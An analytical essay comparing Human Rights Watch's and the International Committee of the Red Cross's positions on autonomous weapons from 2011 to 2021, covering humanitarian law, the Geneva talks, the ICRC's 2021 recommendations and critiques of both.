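# Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross position on autonomous weapons

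## Where Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross stood before 2021

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (HRW) called for a treaty banning the most independent of these weapons in 2012 and has campaigned for one ever since. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) voiced concern in 2011 but did not ask governments for new binding rules until May 2021.

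HRW is a campaigning organisation with staff in more than 40 countries. It investigates abuses, publishes its findings and aims to "pressure those with power to respect rights and secure justice" (*New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, 2020). It has produced much of its work on autonomous weapons with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School.

The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian body that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. It also has a mandate to uphold international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight and protects people who are not fighting. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists strengthening that law as part of the ICRC's mission, and the ICRC has done this partly by pressing for new weapons treaties. Its own paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), cites its 1918 appeal against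 chemical weapons, its advocacy of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and its part in the later bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. States agreed to the laser ban before any army had used the weapon. The ICRC had therefore already supported a pre-emptive ban, and its caution over autonomous weapons did not come from a general objection to such bans.

### The law and the Geneva talks

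Much of the legal argument depends on three rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and spare the civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm, including in their choice of weapon.

HRW doubted that a machine could follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. In *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a memorandum to diplomats, it pointed out that many fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to judge a person's intentions, partly from cues such as their emotional state. As for proportionality, a small change in the facts can change the lawful response, and a programmer cannot foresee every set of facts. However, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, suggested in a 2011 speech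 that robots might in some cases harm fewer civilians than conventional weapons (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012, *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*). If so, one could argue that the rule of precaution requires a commander to consider using them.

Both organisations also rely on the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899. It protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" when no specific treaty rule covers them. Lawyers disagree over whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or only an ethical guide.

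An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, which is the sensor data it uses to identify a target. For a human target, that might be a certain weight, heat or sound. The person who activates the weapon does not choose a particular vehicle or person to strike, which is why the ICRC stressed that users cannot know exactly when, where or why an attack will take place. With a cruise missile, someone has chosen what it will hit and when, even though it may fly much further.

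Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. In the journal *Ethik und Militär* in 2014, Steve Goose, then director of HRW's arms division, described the convention as a slow forum that the United States, Russia and China generally dominated. It still took up autonomous weapons quickly. In November 2013, according to HRW's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts the following May. A more formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. By October 2020 the CCW had held eight meetings on the subject but had not opened treaty negotiations.

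### From a ban to a three-part treaty

On 19 November 2012, HRW and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on what they called fully autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". In its news release, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a treaty that would "absolutely prohibit" their development, production and use. It argued that the weapons could not satisfy distinction or proportionality, would feel no compassion for their victims, and would leave an accountability gap because courts would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for what the machine did. HRW acknowledged that no such weapon existed yet. This was part of its case for acting early, since Goose expected governments to become harder to persuade as they invested more in the technology.

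*Passing the Baton*, by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (HRW), dates the origins of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to October 2012, when HRW invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. The campaign launched publicly in April 2013. Wareham coordinated it until March 2021, and HRW staff wrote or delivered several of its main statements, so the campaign's position in these years is hard to separate from HRW's.

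Some critics wanted restrictions instead of a ban. Goose answered in *Ethik und Militär* that if rules confined the weapons to certain places or purposes, armies that already owned them would be tempted to use them elsewhere "in the heat of battle". He also argued that a ban would stigmatise the weapons, which might restrain even governments outside the treaty. Other critics said autonomous weapons could operate lawfully where there were no civilians. HRW replied in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) that cluster munitions had been defended in a similar way, on the grounds that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but armies had gone on to use them widely in populated areas.

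The idea of human control was present early on, but it moved gradually to the centre of the demand. At a CCW meeting in March 2019, Wareham (2019), in her *Statement on Options for Future Work*, asked for a treaty that would ban weapons operating without meaningful human control and would also "enshrine the principle" that states must maintain such control. Eight months later came the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Bonnie Docherty of HRW and the Harvard clinic prepared it with her students. The proposed treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs, and would impose these obligations:

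- A general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It attaches to conduct and not to any particular technology, so that it would still apply to weapons nobody has thought of yet, and it would cover policing as well as war.
- A prohibition on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. One example is a system so complex that its users cannot understand it, with the result that its effects are unpredictable and inexplicable.
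- A possible second prohibition, on weapons that select and engage human beings, whether or not a person has meaningful control over them. The objection is that a machine which identifies people by weight, heat or sound violates their dignity, and may also sort them by age, gender or other social identity.
- Positive obligations, meaning duties to take specified steps, so that people keep meaningful control over every other weapon within the treaty's scope.

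The treaty "should" include the first prohibition but, in weaker wording, "could" include the second. A year later, in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, HRW listed both as parts of the proposed treaty without that distinction and urged states to open negotiations by the end of 2021.

Docherty broke meaningful human control into three groups of components. The first concerns the operator, who should understand the system and its surroundings and have enough time to deliberate. The second covers the machine's predictability and reliability, the information it relays, and whether a person can intervene after activation. The third is operational and includes limits on how long the weapon runs, the area it operates in, and the types of target it can attack. No single component is enough. Docherty left for further study which components a treaty should require, so the proposal's central term was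 still partly undefined.

In 2012, HRW had called for a ban on a single class of future weapons. The treaty proposed in 2019 was broader. It covered some weapons already in service, such as missile defences that fire on incoming projectiles, though these could remain lawful if their users kept them under control. It was also stricter in one respect, because a weapon aimed at people might be illegal even with an attentive operator in charge.

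The positive obligations introduced the kind of restriction on time and place that Goose had thought too weak in 2014. The two positions are compatible, since the restrictions would apply only to weapons that the prohibitions did not already ban. But the prohibitions cover only systems that are uncontrollable "by their nature". If a government can argue that a system is controllable in principle, the prohibition does not apply, and Goose's worry about the heat of battle becomes relevant again. The campaign answered that the obligations would make it unlawful to use any such system as a fully autonomous weapon, whatever its design.

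### The Red Cross asks for limits

Kellenberger raised the subject at a conference in San Remo in September 2011, more than a year before *Losing Humanity*. He used "autonomous" only for weapons that could learn or adapt, and thought that programming one to obey humanitarian law "may well prove impossible". He wanted governments to consider the legal, ethical and social questions before developing such weapons. At the same conference Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, doubted that autonomous weapons would end accountability, since a person would always have switched the robot on. He also acknowledged that new weapons might be inherently indiscriminate, in which case states would have to ban them.

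By 2014 the ICRC had settled on a broader definition. In *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its address to the first CCW meeting, it counted as autonomous any weapon that can independently select and attack targets, however simple its software. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) explained that this definition included some weapons already in use, such as defences against incoming rockets and loitering munitions that search a wide area for targets. The ICRC wanted to learn from these weapons what made some of them acceptable. HRW could call for a ban on its whole category because it had defined that category by the feature it objected to, the absence of meaningful human control. The ICRC's category included both acceptable and unacceptable weapons, so a ban on all of it would have prohibited defensive systems that few people objected to.

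The 2014 address consisted mostly of questions for governments, including whether autonomy was necessary at all if a remote operator could do the same job. The ICRC spoke of "deep discomfort" with any weapon that puts the use of force beyond human control, but in a notice published that year the ICRC (2014) said it was "not at this time joining calls for a moratorium or ban". It asked governments to carry out thorough legal reviews of new weapons, which it regarded as an existing duty.

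The ICRC repeated the point in April 2015, in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), and added that its thinking "continues to evolve". This time it also asked governments, which broadly agreed that people must keep control over the selection and attack of targets, to agree on a framework for deciding what makes that control meaningful or adequate. The ICRC (2021) later dated its call for internationally agreed limits to 2015.

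The ICRC left open what legal form those limits should take. In April 2016 it described three routes: better national reviews of new weapons, a definition that singled out the problematic ones, or an agreed account of the human control that law and ethics require. It preferred the third, combined with better reviews, and accepted that work on the second or third might end in "regulation or prohibition". It remained less worried than HRW about accountability. It conceded that a programmer or commander might lack the knowledge or intent required for a war-crimes conviction, but thought there might be no accountability gap as long as a human decided to deploy the weapon.

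The ICRC's tone became firmer from 2017. In its statement to the *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, at the first session of the governmental experts that November, it said that states "must now work to establish limits". The biggest change in substance came with its ethics paper in April 2018. The paper grew out of a two-day meeting of independent experts in August 2017, which Wareham attended, but the ICRC presented the conclusions as its own.

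The ICRC began by asking whether it would be wrong to leave the decision to kill to a computer-controlled process even if an autonomous weapon complied with every rule, a question that better technology cannot settle. Defenders of the weapons replied that precision might spare lives, which the ICRC recorded as the main ethical argument in their favour. The opposing view was that how a person dies matters as well as whether they die, and that human beings cannot hand moral responsibility to a machine. The ICRC held that there had to be a direct connection between someone's reasons for activating the weapon in those particular circumstances and what the attack then did. It did not consider it enough that people had built the weapon and switched it on.

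These concerns are strongest when the target is a person. The ICRC concluded that they might have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons and even limiting some uses against objects. The paper did not call for a prohibition, but it raised that possibility 19 months before the campaign wrote that a treaty "could" outlaw weapons that target people. The ICRC also reported a 2017 Ipsos survey of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which 56 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 percent supported them, but warned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience.

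In March 2019 the ICRC was still asking whether the problem called for new "policies, standards or rules". In a June 2020 study produced by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and colleagues offered practical measures of human control as a basis for international limits, "whether rules, standards or best practices". The ICRC's own joint study thus treated non-binding best practice as one acceptable outcome less than a year before the ICRC recommended binding law.

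### How the campaign spoke of the Red Cross

HRW wanted the ICRC involved from the start. At the campaign's first conference, in London on 22 April 2013, Goose told about 65 activists that success would require a wide coalition, a core group of sympathetic governments, and engagement with the ICRC and UN agencies (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). An ICRC representative attended as an observer. In *ICRC on new technologies and warfare* (2013), the campaign called the ICRC "a valued partner" in earlier disarmament work and noted that the ICRC was still "considering its position".

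That was accurate, and Goose was just as careful the next year. In Ethik und Militär, he wrote that the European Parliament and more than 270 scientists had called for a ban. In a separate sentence, he listed the ICRC and the UN secretary-general among those who had "expressed concerns". He also recalled that governments had come to accept the ICRC's judgement on blinding lasers, a precedent he plainly hoped to see repeated.

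HRW cited the ICRC as a legal authority well before the ICRC took a side. Both the 2013 memorandum and the 2014 paper quoted the ICRC's respected 1987 commentary on the Geneva Conventions' additional protocols, which calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith". HRW itself applied this to robots, adding that many people would agree machines cannot possess either quality. In the 2013 memorandum, HRW also followed the ICRC in describing the principle of humanity as one of compassion and protection. It preferred this to a narrower reading, under which the principle only forbids methods of war that serve no definite military advantage. The broader reading helps the case for a ban because a machine has no compassion.

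By 2019 Docherty was also drawing on the ICRC for the design of the proposed treaty. The *Key Elements* lists predictability and reliability as components of meaningful human control, and Docherty cited the ICRC's March statement to the governmental experts for the meaning of both words (ICRC 2019). A weapon is predictable to the degree that it operates as people expect, and reliable to the degree that it performs consistently.

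## What the Red Cross recommended in May 2021

On 12 May 2021 Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, told diplomats in an online briefing that governments should adopt new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Until then the ICRC had left open what legal form any limits should take. In a background paper released that day, the ICRC (2021) wrote that it was now "convinced" the limits should be law.

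The ICRC wanted new rules for two reasons. They would spell out how existing humanitarian law constrains these weapons, and they would add to that law where it fell short, especially on ethics. Without binding rules, it feared, new military practices would wear away the protection that people in war already have. It still welcomed political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria, as complements to a treaty. Its three recommendations were:

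- Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from "sufficiently" understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.
- Prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
- Regulate the design and use of all other autonomous weapons.

In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the disarmament group Article 36 thought the structure of the recommendations mattered as well as the call for law, because people in the debate had been talking past each other for years. It noted that the French defence ministry's ethics committee had also recently treated some of these weapons as unacceptable and others as needing regulation.

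### Unpredictable weapons

Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree because its user does not choose the specific target. A weapon that stays active for longer, covers a larger area or operates in a busier place is more likely to encounter something its user did not foresee. A commander can reduce this risk by, for example, activating the weapon briefly over an empty stretch of sea.

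A weapon's design can also make it unpredictable, even in a quiet environment. Machine learning software derives its own rules from data, and people may find it extremely difficult to work out how a sensor reading leads to a strike. Some software could also keep learning during use and change its targeting parameters, so that the weapon no longer behaves as it did when government lawyers reviewed it or when the commander activated it.

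Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or nobody can limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argued that some autonomous weapons fall into this category because of how they are triggered. If users cannot reasonably anticipate what will set a weapon off, they cannot know whether it will strike soldiers or civilians. They therefore have no basis for deciding where and for how long they can activate it while keeping the harm within legal bounds. Nobody can explain afterwards why it struck a particular person either, which makes it harder to hold someone responsible.

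On this reasoning, the first prohibition partly restates existing law, and a treaty would clarify which weapons that law already forbids. The words "designed or used" extend the prohibition to a weapon that engineers understand well but that someone activates in a place where nobody can foresee its effects.

The prohibition needs a threshold for "sufficiently", since all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable, but the ICRC did not give one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* that if governments took up the recommendations, the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

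Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues developed the objection in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They argued that predictability is a matter of degree, and that real weapons fall between simple mechanical systems and ones so erratic that no army would deploy them. They also doubted that predictability alone should decide whether a weapon is acceptable, since a highly unpredictable system that could do only negligible damage might be. They would weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity and ask a broad international forum how much risk to tolerate. But they conceded that it is hard to say who belongs in such a forum, so their method would shift the disagreement to that question rather than end it.

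The threshold matters most for machine learning. If opaque software is enough to make a weapon unpredictable, the prohibition could cover almost any weapon that recognises targets with a neural network, even if its software never changes after testing. If good test results count as prediction, the prohibition would cover far fewer weapons. The ICRC's wording supports the stricter reading because it requires understanding and explanation as well as prediction. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also supports that reading, since it lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons.

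Maurer said in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* that the ICRC's recommendations "need further elaboration", and the paper ended by inviting governments to discuss what exactly the prohibitions and regulations would cover. In March 2024 the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed treaty wording that replaced "sufficiently" with a two-part test. First, the user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, particularly what will trigger it. Second, the user must be able to predict the weapon's effects and limit them as humanitarian law requires.

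The ICRC explained that users would need "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. That is still a matter of degree, but the new wording at least specifies what the user has to know. Commanders also already have to meet a standard of reasonableness when they estimate civilian harm under the rule of proportionality.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC gave an ethical argument and a legal one for its second prohibition. The ethical argument, which built on its 2018 paper, was that if nobody deliberates about a killing, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person killed. The ICRC added that a soldier can show restraint by holding fire even when the law would allow a shot, and it called killing without such human judgement "death by algorithm".

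The ICRC said that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, not only to those that target them. Yet it recommended regulating weapons that target vehicles rather than prohibiting them, even though a tank's crew can also die because a sensor reading matched a target profile. It acknowledged that people who object to machines deciding who dies do not always make clear which weapons they would rule out. The line between weapons that target people and those that target objects is therefore partly a judgement about where the objection is strongest.

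The legal argument concerns who may be attacked. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they are hors de combat, meaning they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to go on. The ICRC argued that people join in fighting, surrender and react to wounds in too many ways for a programmer to capture in a standard target profile. It also argued that their status can change within moments, so a commander's assumption at launch may be false by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations.

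Heller (2023), an international lawyer, disputes the first difficulty in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the test is the soldier's visible behaviour, not their state of mind. The ICRC's own 1987 legal commentary describes recognised signs, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands. Heller concludes that recognising a surrender is an object-recognition task, which machines can learn. He argues similarly that civilians who shoot at soldiers or deliver ammunition to the front line are taking part in the fighting whatever their motives, though he accepts that intent remains relevant in some situations.

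His argument is stronger for the standard gestures than for other cases, such as an unconscious soldier, who makes no gesture. But the ICRC later pointed out that even the white flag is ambiguous, because some governments read it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

The ICRC cited as a precedent the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons in the sense that the victim sets them off. The treaty did not ban anti-vehicle mines, so governments had already distinguished between weapons triggered by people and weapons triggered by objects. More than 160 states have joined the treaty, but Trabucco and Heller discount the precedent in *Beyond the Ban* because, they say, nearly every state that has made, traded or used the mines has either stayed out or rejected a categorical ban. The precedent shows that a treaty can make this distinction, but it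 gives less reason to expect the main military powers to accept it.

The ICRC also argued that the prohibition matched current practice, since it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. That claim was open to question. Article 36 pointed to a UN panel's March 2021 report on the fighting in Libya. According to the panel, drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters a year earlier. The panel said that operators could program the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link. The passage does not establish that any weapon selected a person by itself, so it does not refute the ICRC. But the ICRC itself warned that existing weapons were a small step from attacking people autonomously. Remote-controlled guns at some borders and military bases already picked out human targets and waited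 for a person to authorise fire, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could let them fire without authorisation.

### Limits on everything else

The third recommendation would turn existing military habits into law. Armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, for short periods, away from civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC expected those habits to weaken as armies sought weapons that could roam further and attack more kinds of target. It proposed a combination of four kinds of limit:

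- **Targets.** Governments could restrict the weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. The status of other objects depends on how people are using them. Soldiers may be driving one vehicle while civilians drive an identical one nearby, and a target profile based on shape would match both. An army may also stop using a civilian vehicle after the weapon's launch but before its strike.
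- **Duration, area and scale.** With less time, less ground to cover and fewer strikes, the user can better foresee the effects, and circumstances have less chance to change.
- **Situations of use.** Governments could keep the weapons to places without civilians, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes, or a fenced military compound.
- **Human supervision.** A person should be able to follow what the weapon is doing, intervene in time and switch it off.

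Maurer described a possible accident in which a weapon's sensors react to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports. The weapon starts striking every bus over a wide area, and its user has no way to stop it. A cap on the number of strikes would reduce the deaths, keeping the weapon away from roads would prevent them, and a working off switch would let the user end the attack.

Supervision is probably the hardest of these limits for armies to accept, because it removes some of the reasons for wanting autonomy. The ICRC's list of claimed military benefits includes faster attacks, larger swarms and the ability to keep fighting when an enemy jams communications. An operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot switch it off. General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said in January 2021 that he was not sure any human could keep up with a drone swarm, Defense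 One reported. The ICRC's 2024 draft wording made some allowance for these problems. It required supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and required any weapon that its user could not switch off to be able to destroy or disable itself.

The 2021 text was loose in other ways. It introduced the limits on targets and situations with "such as" and proposed no maximum duration or area. Governments could therefore endorse the recommendation and still disagree about whether an army may use an autonomous weapon in a city.

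### The claim that machines would do better

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that machines could obey humanitarian law better than soldiers do. According to Trabucco and Heller, human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In one incident, American soldiers fired on women and girls who were cutting grass, killing one and injuring four. Earlier attacks in the area had led the soldiers to expect an enemy, and they mistook the sickles for guns. A machine does not get tired or fear for its life, so it could wait for more information before firing. Heller adds that if this spared civilians, the rule of precaution would require an army that had such a weapon to use it.

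The ICRC's 2021 paper had rejected the comparison behind this claim, because a person uses the weapon in either case and the law binds that person, not the machine. It said the proper comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who activate autonomous weapons without specifically choosing the targets. The second group must make their legal judgements earlier and with less information. The ICRC concluded that autonomous weapons worsen the difficulties people already face.

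Trabucco and Heller quote the ICRC's paper but do not address this reply. They write that both sides accept the comparison between soldiers and machines, although the ICRC had expressly rejected it. They also say the ICRC assumes that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law. The ICRC claimed only that people could hardly use such weapons against other people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

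The ICRC chose the better comparison, but that does not prove its conclusion. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has more to predict, while no frightened soldier has to tell a sickle from a gun in a few seconds. The ICRC offered no figures on whether autonomous weapons would cause more mistakes than they prevent. Trabucco and Heller have no direct comparison either. They say no research has tested soldiers and machines on the same tasks, and they call for it.

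The evidence for the machines is also thin. Heller cited a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy. Trabucco and Heller cited a security scanner called PatScan that identified weapons with nearly 95 percent accuracy. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced both figures to the companies' own material. The scanner figure came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like malls and hotels. Neither test involved camouflage or an enemy trying to deceive the sensor, so the results don't show whether machine vision can cope with either, though it may well improve enough to do so.

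Schwarz and Renic want people to compare soldiers with autonomous weapons as they actually perform, not with an imagined perfect system. Their example of operators approving as many as 80 computer-suggested targets in an hour also shows a problem with the ICRC's definition. Those operators formally choose each target, so their weapons fall outside the definition, but it is doubtful that they exercise much of the judgement the ICRC wants to protect.

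The ICRC's other answer, which does not depend on casualty figures, was that limits on autonomous weapons would not stop armies from using the same sensors and software to help a person aim more accurately. If a system can distinguish a sickle from a gun, it can show a soldier the difference before the soldier fires. This removes much of the humanitarian case for autonomy, except where events move too fast for a person to look or jamming cuts the link to the weapon.

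Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that the rights to life and dignity would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. Trabucco and Heller reply that this means preferring more deaths to fewer simply because people do the killing. The ICRC based its second prohibition on dignity as well as law, so proof that the weapons perform better would undercut only its legal argument. Heller (2025) replies to Schwarz, Renic and another critic in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

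## How Human Rights Watch used and compared the recommendation in 2021

On 13 May 2021, the day after Maurer's briefing, Human Rights Watch published a short dispatch titled *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban*. HRW began by writing that the ICRC was calling on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC's recommendations do not contain the term "fully autonomous weapons". They would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest.

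HRW uses "killer robot" to mean a weapon that operates without meaningful human control, so the headline is consistent with its own usage. A ban on such weapons need not affect a warship's missile defences. But few people who see the headline will know this definition, and a reader could easily conclude that the ICRC wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. Defense One, reporting on the same speech, used the word "limits" in its headline. HRW was more precise in its second paragraph, which said the proposed rules would "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

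Even in HRW's narrow sense, the headline is accurate only if the ICRC's two prohibitions cover every weapon that lacks meaningful human control. HRW did not state that assumption until December.

The dispatch also quoted Maurer as hoping for "political action at the international level". In the speech, Maurer went on to name CCW meetings as one place for that action. HRW left this out and argued a few paragraphs later for a new process to negotiate a treaty. That proposal was HRW's own, but it did not contradict the ICRC, since Maurer had promised to support "all initiatives" that dealt effectively with the problem.

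### How much the Red Cross's support was worth

HRW thought the ICRC's decision might be a turning point because no international arms treaty in recent decades had gone through "without its support and participation". Taken literally, this claim is too broad, since the United States and Russia negotiated New START, their 2010 nuclear treaty, between themselves. It is more plausible for humanitarian treaties on particular weapons. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, told Defense One that the ICRC's position had greatly affected the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and called its new recommendation "potentially game-changing".

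However, the ICRC's support does not make the states that own a weapon join a treaty on it. The ICRC also worked with the governments and campaigners behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States adopted that treaty by 122 votes to one, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. HRW named Russia and the United States as the main obstacles to talks on autonomous weapons.

Scharre expected many governments to look to the ICRC for guidance. He called its position nuanced because it drew both on advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and on the US government's emphasis on complying with existing law. If that balance made the ICRC persuasive to governments outside the campaign, HRW made the recommendation less persuasive to them by presenting it as support for a ban.

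### The Kargu-2 in Libya

To show that the matter was urgent, HRW pointed to the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It cited the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's report as one "issued last year", but the report went to the Security Council with the panel's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

HRW also changed the quotation's meaning by shortening it. Rešlová's case study in the ICRC's online casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the full passage, which leaves open whether remotely piloted drones carried out the attacks. HRW named only the Kargu-2, so its readers could not see that possibility.

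It is also unclear how the Kargu-2 was used. In an article from The Verge that Rešlová also reprints, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the UN report "heavily implies" that the weapon used machine learning to find its targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that "we don't necessarily know". He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The Verge reported that the retreating forces had suffered "significant casualties", but the UN panel used those words about the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

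HRW did not mention that the ICRC had said a day earlier that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. The UN report did not prove the ICRC wrong. The ICRC kept to its view after the Libya story had made headlines, telling governments on 3 August that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects.

HRW could have made a stronger argument based on the Kargu-2's design. The ICRC's second prohibition covers weapons designed to attack people as well as weapons used that way, and the manufacturer advertised the drone for use against targets including a "person". The prohibition could therefore apply whatever happened in Libya.

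A smaller discrepancy concerns loitering munitions, which HRW said the ICRC regarded as the only real "offensive" autonomous weapons in use. In its May paper, the ICRC also listed certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions, which detect their own targets, for use against warships and tanks.

### The July report and its news release

Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment*, written with the Harvard clinic, is dated July 2021, but HRW released it on 2 August, the day before the governmental experts resumed formal meetings. It reviews what governments said at the CCW's meeting in September 2020. HRW cited the ICRC's statements at that meeting and the ICRC's June 2020 study with SIPRI, but did not cite the May 2021 recommendation in the text or notes. HRW did cite papers that governments submitted in June 2021, so timing does not explain the omission. It more likely left the recommendation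 out because the report was about governments' positions.

In the accompanying news release, Human Rights Watch (2021) did cite the May recommendation and summarised it accurately, including both prohibitions and the regulation of other systems. But it introduced the summary by saying a growing number of countries, institutions and others had "reiterated their desire" for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC had not asked for a ban on any of these weapons before May, so it was not repeating an earlier request. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the December news release for its next report, used nearly the same two sentences.

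*Areas of Alignment* has a similar problem in its account of governments' views. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke in September 2020 used the term "human control". Human Rights Watch (HRW) reasoned that requiring meaningful human control is "effectively equivalent" to prohibiting systems that lack it, and concluded that states had explicitly or implicitly endorsed such a prohibition. The logic is reasonable, but a government that uses the phrase may still oppose a treaty. HRW's notes list India among the states that referred to meaningful human control, yet by December 2021 it was naming India as a leading opponent of new law.

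### Whether existing law is enough

By late 2021 CCW members agreed that humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons but disagreed about whether it was adequate. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, published on 1 December, Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 20 states that had argued for new law at the September–October session, in addition to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents of new law, while China took no clear position. The US delegation said that existing law and national measures to implement it were sufficient.

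HRW treated this disagreement as a reason for a treaty and quoted the ICRC in support. On 29 September the ICRC had warned that some states might develop and use weapons "that others consider incompatible with international humanitarian law", and said this showed the need to clarify and strengthen the law. HRW represented the ICRC fairly here, since both argued that legal uncertainty would put people at risk.

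Portugal had proposed a more modest remedy, a non-binding compendium of the existing rules, which it said would not rule out a treaty. Australia, India, Russia and the United States supported the idea, but the Philippines called it a "distraction". A compendium could settle little if governments disagreed about what the rules required. A treaty would also be limited, because it binds only the states that join. HRW answered that treaties can also influence states that do not join, and noted that the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since other states adopted the 2008 ban.

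Hitoshi Nasu, then a professor of international law at Exeter, defended existing law in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Nasu argued that the law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that a commander could avoid most of the difficulty by confining a drone like the Kargu-2 to a battlefield without civilians. Nasu added that knowingly using a drone that cannot spare the wounded or surrendering might amount to an order to give no quarter, which is also illegal. Nasu saw no accountability gap, since commanders are responsible for every weapon they use, but conceded that image recognition might miss a soldier who was unconscious or had internal injuries.

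Nasu's conditions resemble the ICRC's third recommendation, since both would keep the weapons away from civilians. But Nasu would leave commanders to derive the conditions from general rules, while the ICRC wants states to write them into a treaty. Opponents of new law can also cite the ICRC in support, because it believes existing law already prohibits some unpredictable weapons.

Existing law has no specific rule against letting an algorithm select a lawful human target, so banning this on ethical grounds would require a new rule. HRW added that humanitarian law focuses on how weapons are used and does little to prevent an arms race in building them. It also applies only in armed conflict, but police forces might want autonomous weapons too.

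Nasu was unconvinced by the ethical case. Long-range artillery already kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and Nasu asked why a drone that harmed fewer civilians would be less humane. HRW relied on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that respect for dignity requires someone to recognise the target as human and consider whether the killing is justified. An artillery crew firing at a map reference hardly meets that standard either. A better reply, drawn from the ICRC's definition, is that someone has at least chosen where and when the shells will land. It is debatable whether that choice is enough to make artillery morally different.

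### Unpredictable weapons and uncontrolled ones

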